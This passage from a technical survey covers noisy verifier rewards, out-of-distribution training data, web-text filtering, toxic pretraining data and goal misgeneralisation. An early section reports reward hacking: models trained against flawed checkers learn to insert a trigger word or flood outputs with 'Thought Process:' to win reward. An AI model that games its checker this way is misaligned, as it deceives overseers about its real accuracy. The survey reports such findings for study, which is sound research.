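In theory, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect checker, though at J = 0.5 it needs roughly twice as many steps. The experiments do not establish this, because they lasted only two passes and the noisy runs ended with lower accuracy. The claim also fails in theory when there is a KL penalty, because training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a less reliable checker leaves the model with more wrong answers.

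### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The analysis so far assumes that a checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. If the errors also depend on something the model can control, they can become more frequent during training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly rewarded answers containing a trigger, the word "python". The model's accuracy was 85.6% with a clean checker but 0.6% with this one. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

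Language models used to check answers can have similar weaknesses. One such judge tended to accept answers that began with phrases typical of careful reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". The judge's error rate before training can badly underestimate this danger, because the model may rarely produce such phrases at first.

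### The dispute over wrong reference answers

A checker can also be wrong because its reference answer is wrong. This error stays the same throughout training, like wrong labels in supervised learning. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question with a wrong reference answer, and 8 are correct while 6 match the wrong reference. GRPO gives these 6 an advantage of 1.29 and all the others, including the correct ones, −0.77. Writing more answers does not help, because the checker compares each one with the same wrong reference.

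It was therefore surprising when *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly after training on reference answers that were all supposedly wrong. These answers were mistakes the model itself had made on a large collection of maths problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of what it reached when trained on correct answers.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a random sample of 20 of these answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to recognise the key's answer written in a different form.

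They then cleaned the whole set by having GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, comparing these with the supposedly wrong answer using a program, and having GPT-5 look for matches the program had missed. This removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems. That share is much lower than the 8 out of 20 in the first sample, but a final manual check of 100 examples found no errors by GPT-5. Any correct answers still labelled wrong would make wrong answers look less harmful than they are.

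Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several kinds of reward.

| Reward | Result on maths tests |
|---|---|
| Match with the correct answer | Best results |
| Match with the model's own wrong answer | 8.5 to 10 points below training on correct answers |
| Any answer in the required format | Equal to or up to 5.6 points above training on wrong answers |
| Match with a random answer, such as a whole number from 1 to 1,000 | 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model |

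Training on the wrong answers still improved the model's score on its first attempt. The format result suggests that this is because the model learned to put its final answer in the required place, which it had to do to earn any reward. This habit carries over to new problems, while the wrong answers to training problems mostly do not. With several attempts at each problem, however, the model scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model, because training had narrowed the range of its answers without teaching it to find new solutions.

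The wrong answers were easy to learn because they came from the same model. On average, the model received about two and a half times as much reward when trained on them as when trained on correct answers, so a high training reward did not indicate progress. The harm grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were.

Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier claims of robustness are invalid. Their results show that wrong answers are a poor substitute for correct ones, but the removed 16.4% may not explain the whole difference from Shao and colleagues' result, because the two results come from separate training runs.

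### Why the corrections did not help

Zhu and Kang also tested five refinements of GRPO on data in which half of the reference answers were wrong. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct answers, and none consistently improved on ordinary GRPO trained on the same noisy data. One of the five was the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, which used the true proportion of wrong answers.

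The correction fails because it replaces every reward of 1 with one number and every reward of 0 with a smaller one. In the example with 16 answers, the 6 that match the wrong reference still rank above the 8 correct ones. One cannot tell from the overall error rate which questions have a wrong reference answer. In the format test of Cai and colleagues, by contrast, correct answers always had a better chance of passing than wrong ones, so the ranking was right on average. Zhu and Kang did not test the backward correction, but it also preserves the order of the rewards, so it has the same limitation.

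### Natural errors in database questions

Zhu and Kang's other main experiment used human errors. In Text2SQL tasks, a model translates a question in ordinary language into a query in the database language SQL, and a program checks whether the query returns the same result as a reference query. Zhu and Kang randomly sampled 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used training set. One researcher proposed corrections and another verified them. They changed 372 examples (62%).

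They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion weights on either the original or the corrected examples, and tested them on questions whose answers other experts had corrected. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1% lower after training on the original examples. With the forward correction, it was still 5.1 to 16.3% lower than after training on the corrected examples. This is strong evidence that natural reference errors reduce accuracy, because the two training sets contained the same questions and the errors were not artificial. However, both sets were small, and errors might reduce accuracy less in a large data set with a lower error rate.

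### Random rewards and the role of the base model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues also rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, regardless of what it wrote. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Cleaning the reference answers does not explain this gain. Random rewards have J = 0, so according to the analysis of Rad and colleagues the model should not have improved.

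Gupta and Joshi regard the cause as unresolved. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which can strengthen the model's existing habits. If one step may raise a token's probability by at most 20%, a token with probability 0.1 cannot go above 0.12, but a token with probability 0.9 never reaches its limit because no probability can exceed 1. Random rewards could therefore favour common tokens over rare ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in a style resembling computer code, and strengthening this habit may improve its answers.

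Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gain from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition. A third group argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that the strength of the starting model is more important. They found gains on some models outside the Qwen family, whereas Shao and colleagues had found that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

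The starting model also affects how much ordinary noise the training can tolerate. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a Qwen model's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

Gupta and Joshi think much of the remaining disagreement is about different kinds of error. Random flips mostly slow learning, while wrong reference answers that match the model's own mistakes reduce accuracy as their share grows. The evidence for this distinction comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and any Qwen2.5-Math result on MATH-500 may partly reflect memorisation of the test. The Text2SQL experiment is less affected by these problems because it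 did not use maths tests and three of its five models came from other families.

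## Adding examples from another distribution to the training set

An example can have a correct label and still come from the wrong population. Developers often accept such examples because they have too few from the target distribution. A hospital with 100 labelled scans might borrow scans from another hospital that uses different equipment. The borrowed scans make the model less dependent on which 100 scans the first hospital happened to collect, so they reduce variance. They also pull the model towards answers that suit the other hospital, which introduces bias. (In this section, OOD means outside the target distribution.)

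### A threshold estimated from two populations

De Silva and colleagues work out this trade-off for a classifier whose input is a single number. In the target distribution, the two classes form bell curves with variance 1, centred at equal distances on either side of 0, so the best threshold is 0. The classifier averages the training examples of each class and places its threshold halfway between the two averages. It trains on n target examples and m OOD examples without distinguishing between them. In the OOD examples, both classes are shifted to the right by a distance D.

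The OOD examples alone would place the threshold at D on average. They make up m/(n + m) of the data, so they move it by mD/(n + m). Chance differences between samples add a variance of 1/(n + m). The expected squared error of the threshold is therefore

(mD/(n + m))² + 1/(n + m)

With 100 target examples and D = 0.3, this gives:

| OOD examples | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
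| 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 6 | 0.0003 | 0.0094 | 0.0097 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.0083 | 0.0108 |
| 100 | 0.0225 | 0.0050 | 0.0275 |
| No limit | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.0900 |

Adding out-of-distribution examples can raise the error much more than it can lower it. Six examples lower it by less than 3%, while a very large number makes it nine times as high.

The error is lowest when OOD examples make up a share of 1/(2nD²) of the training data, and at twice that share it is back to what it was with no OOD examples. In the example, the best share is 1/18, and adding 13 or more OOD examples gives a higher error than adding none. If the formula gives a best share of 1 or more, adding more OOD examples always lowers the error. With 100 target examples, this happens only when D is below about 0.07.

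The formula also shows that OOD examples are most useful when target examples are scarce. With 10 target examples and the same D, adding about 12 OOD examples lowers the error from 0.100 to 0.072, and adding an unlimited number still lowers it to 0.090. With 1,000 target examples, OOD examples can lower the error by less than 0.3% at best, and adding more than about 11 makes it higher than it would be with none.

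A better threshold may barely reduce the error rate, because the error rate changes slowly near the best threshold. In one of De Silva and colleagues' examples, the class centres are one standard deviation apart, D is 0.16 and there are 100 target examples. By their formula, adding 28 OOD examples, which is close to the best number, lowers the error rate only from 30.94% to 30.93%. Adding an unlimited number raises it to 31.08%. Ben-David and colleagues' bound does not predict this fall and rise, and in this example it is far above the true error.

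### Experiments with image classifiers

Neural networks showed the same pattern on several image data sets. De Silva and colleagues trained networks on a small, fixed set of target images, between 30 and 200 in most tests, and increasing numbers of OOD images.

| Target images | OOD images | Error on target images as OOD images increase |
|---|---|---|
| Birds and cats from CIFAR-10 | The same classes, rotated | Falls for small rotations; falls and then rises for large ones |
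| Frogs and horses from CIFAR-10 | The same classes, blurred | Falls for light blur; falls and then rises for heavy blur |
| Photographs of dogs, elephants and horses (PACS) | Sketches of the same animals | Falls and then rises |
| Photographs of 40 kinds of animal (DomainNet) | Paintings, sketches or quick drawings | Falls and then rises for two of the three styles |
| CIFAR-10, all ten classes | ImageNet photographs of the same classes | Falls steadily |

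The later rise in error did not always cancel the earlier improvement. But when a small network was trained on 50 images rotated by 135° for every upright one, its error was higher than without the rotated images.

In another test, the OOD images showed ships, which shared a label with birds, and trucks, which shared a label with cats. Adding these images at first lowered the error on birds and cats, then raised it. Images of ships and trucks don't show how birds differ from cats, so the early gain probably came from general features such as edges and shapes, although the experiment didn't test this.

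With more target images, the benefit of adding a few OOD images shrank or disappeared, as the threshold model predicts. In tests on rotated digits and on DomainNet, when there were enough target images, the error rose from the first OOD images onwards.

### Unidentified and identified OOD examples

Standard remedies did not remove the harm when the training procedure had no information about which images were OOD. De Silva and colleagues tried random crops and flips on the task with birds, cats, ships and trucks, and also tried pretraining on 14,000 ImageNet photographs of birds and cats. Both lowered the error overall, but it still rose as the number of ships and trucks increased.

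Tuning the training settings did not prevent the rise either, even though the researchers chose them using a validation set that contained only target images. A developer who cannot identify the OOD images could not build such a set.

Weighting the target and OOD losses works much better, but it requires knowing which distribution each example came from. The average loss on target examples gets a weight of α and the average loss on OOD examples gets a weight of 1 − α, as in the analysis by Ben-David and colleagues.

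In the threshold model with 100 target examples, 100 OOD examples and D = 0.3, weighting all examples equally gives an error of 0.0275. Weighting each target example ten times as heavily as an OOD example reduces the error to 0.0091, which is lower than the 0.0100 from target examples alone. With the best weights, adding OOD examples never increases the expected error in this model, because we can always set their weight close to zero.

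In the network experiments, the best α on CIFAR-10 was very close to 1 but never exactly 1, so even very different images were slightly useful. Setting α to one half kept the error falling on PACS, but on CIFAR-10 it did so only in combination with random crops and flips. If target images are rare, most batches contain none, and the network receives only occasional and erratic information about the target task. Filling half or three quarters of every batch with target images improved the results.

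De Silva and colleagues describe weighting as a proof of concept, because choosing α also requires labelled target examples that the network has not trained on. Weighting is most practical when the source of each example is recorded, as with scans from two hospitals.

### OOD images that belong to no class

A network can train on OOD images that belong to none of its target classes. For example, an animal classifier can train on pictures of buildings if the training procedure treats them as showing none of the animals. These pictures contain no direct information about cats and dogs, but they can help the network learn which cues to ignore.

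In *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) propose out-of-distribution data augmented training (OAT). Half of each batch is target images with their usual labels, and the other half is out-of-distribution images with a uniform label, which gives each of the c classes a probability of 1/c. To fit this label, the network must not treat anything in the out-of-distribution images as evidence for a particular class.

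For example, suppose a classifier has two features, each with weight 1. The first is useful, such as the shape of an animal, and the second is unreliable, such as a texture that happens to be common in the training pictures of one class. An OOD image with the texture but no animal shape might have features (0, 2). The classifier gives the first class a probability of 88%, but the uniform label assigns it 50%. The gradient is (0.88 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.76 for the texture weight and 0 for the shape weight, so a training step reduces only the texture weight. If the features are (0, −2), both factors change sign and the gradient is the same.

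This explanation assumes that the OOD images share the unreliable features of the target images but not the useful ones. If they also contained the useful features, training on them would reduce the weights on those features too. Lee and colleagues' theory of adversarial training makes the same assumption, and even then the weights on useful features can shrink, though more slowly than those on unreliable features. The method therefore needs a setting that balances the target and OOD halves of the batch.

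The table shows accuracy on ten ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels, averaged over five runs. All the networks were trained with the same batch size and number of steps, so training with OAT used each target image half as often.

| OOD images | 100 target images | All target images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 86.9% |
| Objects without backgrounds (VisDA-17) | 36.2% | 86.7% |
| Photographs of places (Places365) | 41.8% | 88.4% |
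| The other 990 ImageNet classes | 42.2% | 87.9% |

As with labelled OOD examples, the benefit was larger when target images were scarce. It also depended on which OOD images were used. Those from VisDA-17 lowered accuracy here but raised it at a higher resolution, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict which pairs of data sets will work. Even photographs of house numbers raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.4% to 68.6% with 2,500 target images, but they made no difference with the full training set.

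Lee and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Unlike an ordinary network, one trained with OAT still had a high training error, which supports the idea that uniform labels act as regularisation.

OAT also improved adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 49.9% to 56.8% under a standard attack, but only from 48.3% to 50.0% under a stronger combination of attacks. The second result is a better guide to real robustness, because an attacker can choose the method that works best.

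Another option is to give the network an extra "none of these" class. *Out-distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks* (Abbasi and Gagné, 2018) trained a digit classifier on MNIST and 10,000 pictures of printed letters, with the letters assigned to the extra class. An ordinary network classified letters as digits with an average confidence of about 86%. The network with the extra class put 99.96% of unseen letters in that class, and its accuracy on digits hardly changed (99.47% against 99.50%).

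On CIFAR-10, adding 30,000 images from unrelated CIFAR-100 classes as an extra class lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.5% to 88.6%. Abbasi and Gagné also tested images with small changes designed to cause errors, which they had computed on a different network. Wrong answers fell from 47.6% to 24.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 52.4% to 45.0%, and the network rejected the remaining 30.5%. An extra class can therefore make a classifier safer where a person can check the rejected images, but it did not make the classifier more accurate in this test. The attacks changed each image in one or two steps, and Abbasi and Gagné note that more steps can make attacks more successful.

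### Filtering web text for language models

Language models learn to predict the next token of a text, so they can train on any text without a person labelling it. Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard most of it as spam, repetition or badly formatted text. Filtering moves the training data closer to well-written text but leaves much less data to train on.

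Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of the same sample. The filters kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens. They varied model size and training length to find the lowest loss they could reach with each data set. They measured this loss on three collections of cleaner text, so the unfiltered sample came from a different distribution than the test data.

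The smallest model, with 15 million weights, did better with most of the filters than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. Models with 330 million weights or more eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. The original sample was fixed, so filtering left less text, and models trained on filtered text had to repeat it far more often. The result shows that adding discarded text can help more than repeating good text further, but not that a poor page is as useful as a new good one.

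Adding deliberately damaged text could help. Mohri and colleagues took new web pages, shuffled the words in each, and added them to the original sample in amounts up to eight times its size. Given enough training, models with 330 million weights did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except at the largest amount, where the loss was still falling when training ended. Shuffling preserves which words tend to occur together. Adding strings of random letters mostly made little difference to large models but harmed small ones.

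The threshold classifier of De Silva and colleagues has one threshold for both populations, so it must compromise between them. A large language model can often tell from the first few words whether a page is shuffled, and can make different predictions for shuffled and normal pages. Mohri and colleagues prove a simple version of this idea for a linear model. If the inputs of different tasks are perfectly separable, a model with enough capacity can fit all the tasks without interference, while a smaller one loses some accuracy.

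The advantage of training on shuffled pages disappeared on the first token of a page, which fits this account because the model has no context yet to show whether the page is shuffled. For the same reason, Mohri and colleagues expect false statements in otherwise normal text to do harm. A model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France has no cue to ignore it. In a small check of web pages on four subjects from a standard knowledge test, they found that at least ten times as many pages supported the correct answer as contradicted it.

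The results do not mean that developers should stop filtering now. A model with one billion weights began to do better on unfiltered text than on text from one common filter after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that reaching this point with a full archive of 240 trillion tokens would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. That archive is 24,000 times the size of their largest sample.

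Filtering looks better when enough filtered text remains. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million weights on selected web text, without repeating any of it. They used a popular selection method that trains a classifier to tell a small high-quality collection from ordinary web text, then keeps the pages most like the collection. As selection became stricter, accuracy on school science questions generally improved, but the loss on most of the high-quality collections first fell and then rose.

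The rise occurs because the classifier ranks a page by the ratio of its probability in the high-quality collection to its probability on the web. Suppose encyclopedia articles make up 30% of the collection and 10% of the web, while worked exam answers make up 2% of the collection and 0.1% of the web. The ratio is 3 for the articles and 20 for the exam answers, so a strict filter keeps mainly exam answers, although articles are far more common in the collection. Training on this selection can prepare a model well for a school science test but poorly for predicting the collection as a whole. Nait Saada and colleagues even found cases where training on the selected web text gave better test results than training directly on the high-quality collection.

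### Toxic text in pretraining

Filters also remove insults and hate speech, since a model trained on toxic text is more likely to produce it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that removing all of it can make a model's toxicity harder to control later. They trained models with one billion weights on a cleaned version of Common Crawl plus posts from the internet forum 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the training data, and then tried several methods of reducing the models' toxicity.

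The main method, steering, changes the model's internal signals while it generates text. It uses a direction in these signals that separates toxic from harmless text, and shifts the signals towards the harmless side. If toxic text is rare in the training data, this direction may overlap with those for unrelated concepts, so steering also damages other abilities. In a tiny network with more features than internal dimensions, a rare feature overlapped less with the others as its share of the training data grew. In the language models, simple classifiers applied to the internal signals also recognised toxic text more accurately when the models' training data included 4chan posts.

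The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100, which software assigned to continuations of prompts from the ToxiGen data set. The loss on ordinary web text, in brackets, shows how much the treatment damages the model's general ability.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
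| Medium steering | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

Adding toxic text to the training set made the model more toxic before treatment but less toxic after it. The benefit of steering was greatest at about 10% toxic text and smaller beyond that. Strong steering raised the loss more in the model trained on toxic text, so comparing treatments with a similar loss is fairer. Weak steering of that model gave lower toxicity and a lower loss than medium steering of the model trained without toxic text. The advantage was less consistent on a second set of prompts, where medium steering of the model trained on toxic text gave a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the other model gave 13.3 at 2.88.

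Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so adding 4chan posts increased the total training text from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion with the largest share. The models with a moderate amount of toxic text also did better on a test of general knowledge, which could be due to the additional training. A control group with the same number of extra tokens from a harmless forum would have separated the effect of toxic text from that of more training. The models were small, so the best share of toxic text could differ for current systems.

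### Mixing scarce target text with general text

Developers often want a model to do well on a subject for which little text exists. They must then choose in what proportions to mix that text with general text during training. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) treats this as a search for the proportions that give the lowest loss on the target subject, with model size and the number of training tokens fixed. The paper notes that trying many mixtures on large models takes too much compute, so developers extrapolate from formulas fitted to runs that use less compute.

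Adding general text can improve results on the target data. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), models trained first on general web text and then on target text. Mixing some general text into the second stage lowered the loss on the target. A shorter first stage kept the total number of training steps the same, so the gain did not come from longer training. The improvement was equivalent to 1.87 times as much target data for instruction data, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. Code, which gained least, was also the least similar to the general text, which had passed through a filter that removes code.

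Adding general text also allows more repetitions of scarce target text before the model overfits. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million weights, on target text that included German, Swahili and mathematics. The best number of repetitions reached 15 to 20, well above what earlier work found for training on a single source. Larger models overfitted faster but still learned more from the same target text.

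The best mixture varies from case to case. *From Amateur to Master* (2025) compared several ratios of synthetic text on the target subjects to general text. Equal parts raised the average score on those subjects from 41.1% to 44.1%. One part target text to three parts general text gave 42.6%, and nine parts to one gave 41.4%. The best ratio may also change with the size of the model and the length of training. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fits two formulas to the loss. In the first, the best mixture is the same at every scale, and in the second it depends on the amount of computation. The second formula is more flexible, so it always fits the training runs more closely. Only its predictions for new and larger runs can show whether a mixture chosen on small models is still best for a large one.

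## Training on many sources to reach an unseen one

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model to work on a target distribution from which developers have no examples. For instance, a company may want its diagnostic software to work in hospitals that have never shared a scan. It can train on scans from several other hospitals, but the result may not carry over. In the previous section, examples from another source supplemented a small target set, and too many of them could raise the error. When there are no target examples, other sources can instead show which cues work in one place and fail in another.

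### Cows, camels and backgrounds

A network learning to tell cows from camels can use the animal's shape or the background, since most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Suppose the shape indicates the right animal in 75% of pictures, because many animals are partly hidden, and the background does so in 90% of pictures from the first source. Suppose also that the two cues err independently. When they disagree, the background is more often right, so a network trained on this source alone should follow it. It will then be right on 90% of new pictures from that source, but on only 10% of pictures from a region where 90% of animals stand on the other animal's usual background.

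If we add an equal number of pictures from a second source, where the background is right only 30% of the time, the background is right 60% of the time overall. The shape is still right 75% of the time, so the network does better by following the shape. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 75% on the first source but rises from 10% to 75% in the new region.

A second source does not help if the background works well there too. If the background is 90% accurate in one source and 80% in the other, it averages 85% and still beats the shape. A further source can also undo the benefit of an earlier one. Suppose the background is 90% accurate in the first source and 30% in the second. Adding a third source as large as both together, where the background is 95% accurate, raises the average to 77.5%, and the network should go back to relying on the background.

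Experiments on Colored MNIST show the same effect. In the standard version, the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time, and the colour predicts it 90%, 80% or 10% of the time, depending on the source. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports the accuracy of models trained in the ordinary way on two of these sources and tested on the third.

| Colour is right in the training sources | Average | Colour is right in the test source | Test accuracy |
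|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 10% | 45% | 90% | 67.8% |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 80% | 69.1% |
| 90% and 80% | 85% | 10% | 21.1% |

When the training sources disagreed about colour, the network mostly used shape and came fairly close to the 75% accuracy that shape allows. When they agreed, it mostly used colour and failed on the reversed test.

### Why networks use a cue they do not need

In the example, a network learns to use the background because the shape often indicates the wrong animal. Networks also rely on backgrounds when the shape identifies every animal correctly, which is harder to explain. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, found two causes by studying linear classifiers on tasks where one set of features always gives the right answer and a spurious feature agrees with it only most of the time.

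Training favours small weights. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent with the usual logistic loss slowly approaches the smallest weights that give every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Suppose each picture has a shape score, which is positive for cows and negative for camels, and a background score of +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Among thousands of cows on grass, the least typical has a shape score of only 0.5. The few cows on sand all look typical, with shape scores of at least 5. The camels follow the same pattern with all the signs reversed.

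| | Shape only | Shape and background |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on shape and background | 2 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 0.8 |
| Lowest total score of a cow on grass | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest total score of a cow on sand | 10 | 1.2 |
| Total score of a new, untypical cow (0.5) on sand | 1 | −0.6 |

Both classifiers label every training picture correctly. Training moves towards the second because its weights are much smaller, but that classifier mislabels the new cow as a camel.

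Nagarajan and colleagues prove this as a theorem. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions (cows on sand and camels on grass) by shape, divided by the size needed to fit all the pictures by shape. The weight on the background is then at least 1 − 2√r. If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, and changing the background lowers a score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify a picture that had scored 1. The argument assumes that larger data sets need larger weights, which they confirmed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but did not derive. They suspect the reason is that larger data sets contain more untypical examples.

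The other cause is the speed of learning. In the first steps of training, every example has about the same influence. If the background agrees with the label in a fraction p of the pictures, these steps raise the background's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p is 0.9. Once the classifier gets most pictures right, the updates become tiny, so removing that weight takes very long. The influence of the background relative to the shape shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so training for a million steps instead of a thousand halves it.

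To isolate this second cause, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a spurious cue that matched the label and one with a cue that did not. They repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an image does not change which weights fit the data, so the first cause cannot apply. Networks trained on the repeated images still relied more on the spurious cue, on both digits and CIFAR-10.

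These results suggest that a new source should contain many different exceptions, such as cows on sand. Showing the same few cows on sand more often would reduce the network's early tendency to rely on the background, but the network could still easily fit those few cows with small weights.

### Agents that ran past the coin

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. In CoinRun, a video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Because the coin is always at the end, an agent that runs to the right earns the same reward as one that looks for the coin.

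Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. The researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

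The 100,000 levels varied a great deal, but none of them separated the two goals. When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed far fewer coins in the test, and they missed fewer still when that share was higher. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirms the failure and reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level also learned to collect coins anywhere.

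An agent can collect coins without having learned to look for them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had only seen coins at the right-hand end of the level collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, but an agent that just runs to the right also touches many coins on its way. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared their agents with one that could not see the coin.

The 2% figure also does not carry over to other tasks. Langosco and colleagues took a maze where a mouse had always found cheese in the top right corner and let the cheese appear in a growing area around that corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the area was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of levels that separate the right goal from the wrong one, from 0.001% to 10%. With domain randomisation, which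 draws new training levels at random from a fixed distribution, agents learned the wrong goal in two of three tasks until the share reached about 10%. In the third task, a share of 1% was enough for agents to learn the right goal.

Rare levels have so little effect because training averages reward over all levels. If the highest reward in a level is 1 and the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour in only 1% of levels, an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce such an agent.

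Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret instead. Regret is the best reward achievable in a level minus the reward the agent gets. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a regret of up to 1 when it is elsewhere. The method aims to keep expected regret small even on the worst choice of levels. In practice, a second program collects levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them more often.

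In one of the maze tasks, all versions of this method taught the right goal when 1% of levels distinguished the goals, but domain randomisation did not. The strongest version succeeded in all three tasks at every share of such levels above zero, but it used the exact highest reward possible in each level, which the researchers computed by solving the level. In a more complex task with keys and chests, this version did worse than domain randomisation when it used an estimate of the highest reward instead. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels that distinguish the goals, and that the program can find or create them.

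### Objectives that use the source of each example

Regret-based training looks for situations in which an agent does badly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies a similar idea to labelled data from several known sources. It replaces the average loss of ordinary training with the loss on the worst source:

minimise over the weights: the largest of (loss on source 1, loss on source 2, …, loss on source k)

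In practice, it gives more influence to the sources on which the network currently has the highest loss.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues also proposed in 2019, looks for cues that mean the same thing everywhere. It splits the network into a part Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer:

minimise over Φ and w: loss on source 1 + … + loss on source k, where w must be the best possible classifier on the features Φ in every single source

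In the cow example, the best weight on a cue that is right with probability q is ln(q/(1 − q)). If the background is right 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, its best weights are 2.20 and 1.39. No single w can be best in both, so Φ has to drop the background. The best weight on shape is 1.10 in both sources, so Φ can keep it. The exact condition is hard to enforce in a deep network, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty that is high when rescaling the network's outputs would lower the loss on some source.

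The three objectives can lead a model to rely on different cues. In the next table's example, the background is right 90% of the time in the first source, and the shape is right 75% of the time in both sources. The table shows which cue determines the prediction under each objective when the two disagree.

| Background is right in the second source | Ordinary training | Group DRO | IRM in its exact form |
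|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Shape | Shape | Shape |
| 70% | Background | Shape | Shape |
| 80% | Background | Background | Shape |

Ordinary training favours the cue that performs best on average across the sources, while group DRO favours the cue whose performance in its worst source is best. In the last row, the background performs better than the shape even in the source where the background does worst, so group DRO still favours the background.

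The last row corresponds to the hardest test on Colored MNIST. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* reports that group DRO scored 21.2% on this test, about the same as ordinary training, as expected from the example. IRM should have done much better but scored 21.5%. The paper's own method reached 59.9%, so the training data contained enough information to reject colour.

IRM can work on a closely related task. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, used a version in which colour is right in 90% of the first half of the training data and 60% of the second, so its average is 75%, the same as for shape. Ordinary training still produced a model that relied almost entirely on colour, probably because colour is easier to learn, and the model's accuracy fell sharply when the colours were reversed. IRM avoided this drop.

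Majumdar's own method matched IRM without source labels for the images. It uses the order in which the data were collected. A detector reads the network's internal features in this order and looks for changes in their distribution, and training penalises the network whenever it detects one. In the Colored MNIST test, the network could avoid this penalty by ignoring colour. The method is useful when conditions change gradually, as daylight does, so that the data have no natural division into sources.

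Training on many sources can only remove sensitivity to changes that occur in the training data. In a simulated robot task, Majumdar varied the blue and green parts of the table's colour during training. The robot then coped with a much greener table, but nothing in its training would have made it ignore a change in red. The same limit follows from Rajput's condition for penalties.

### How ordinary training compares

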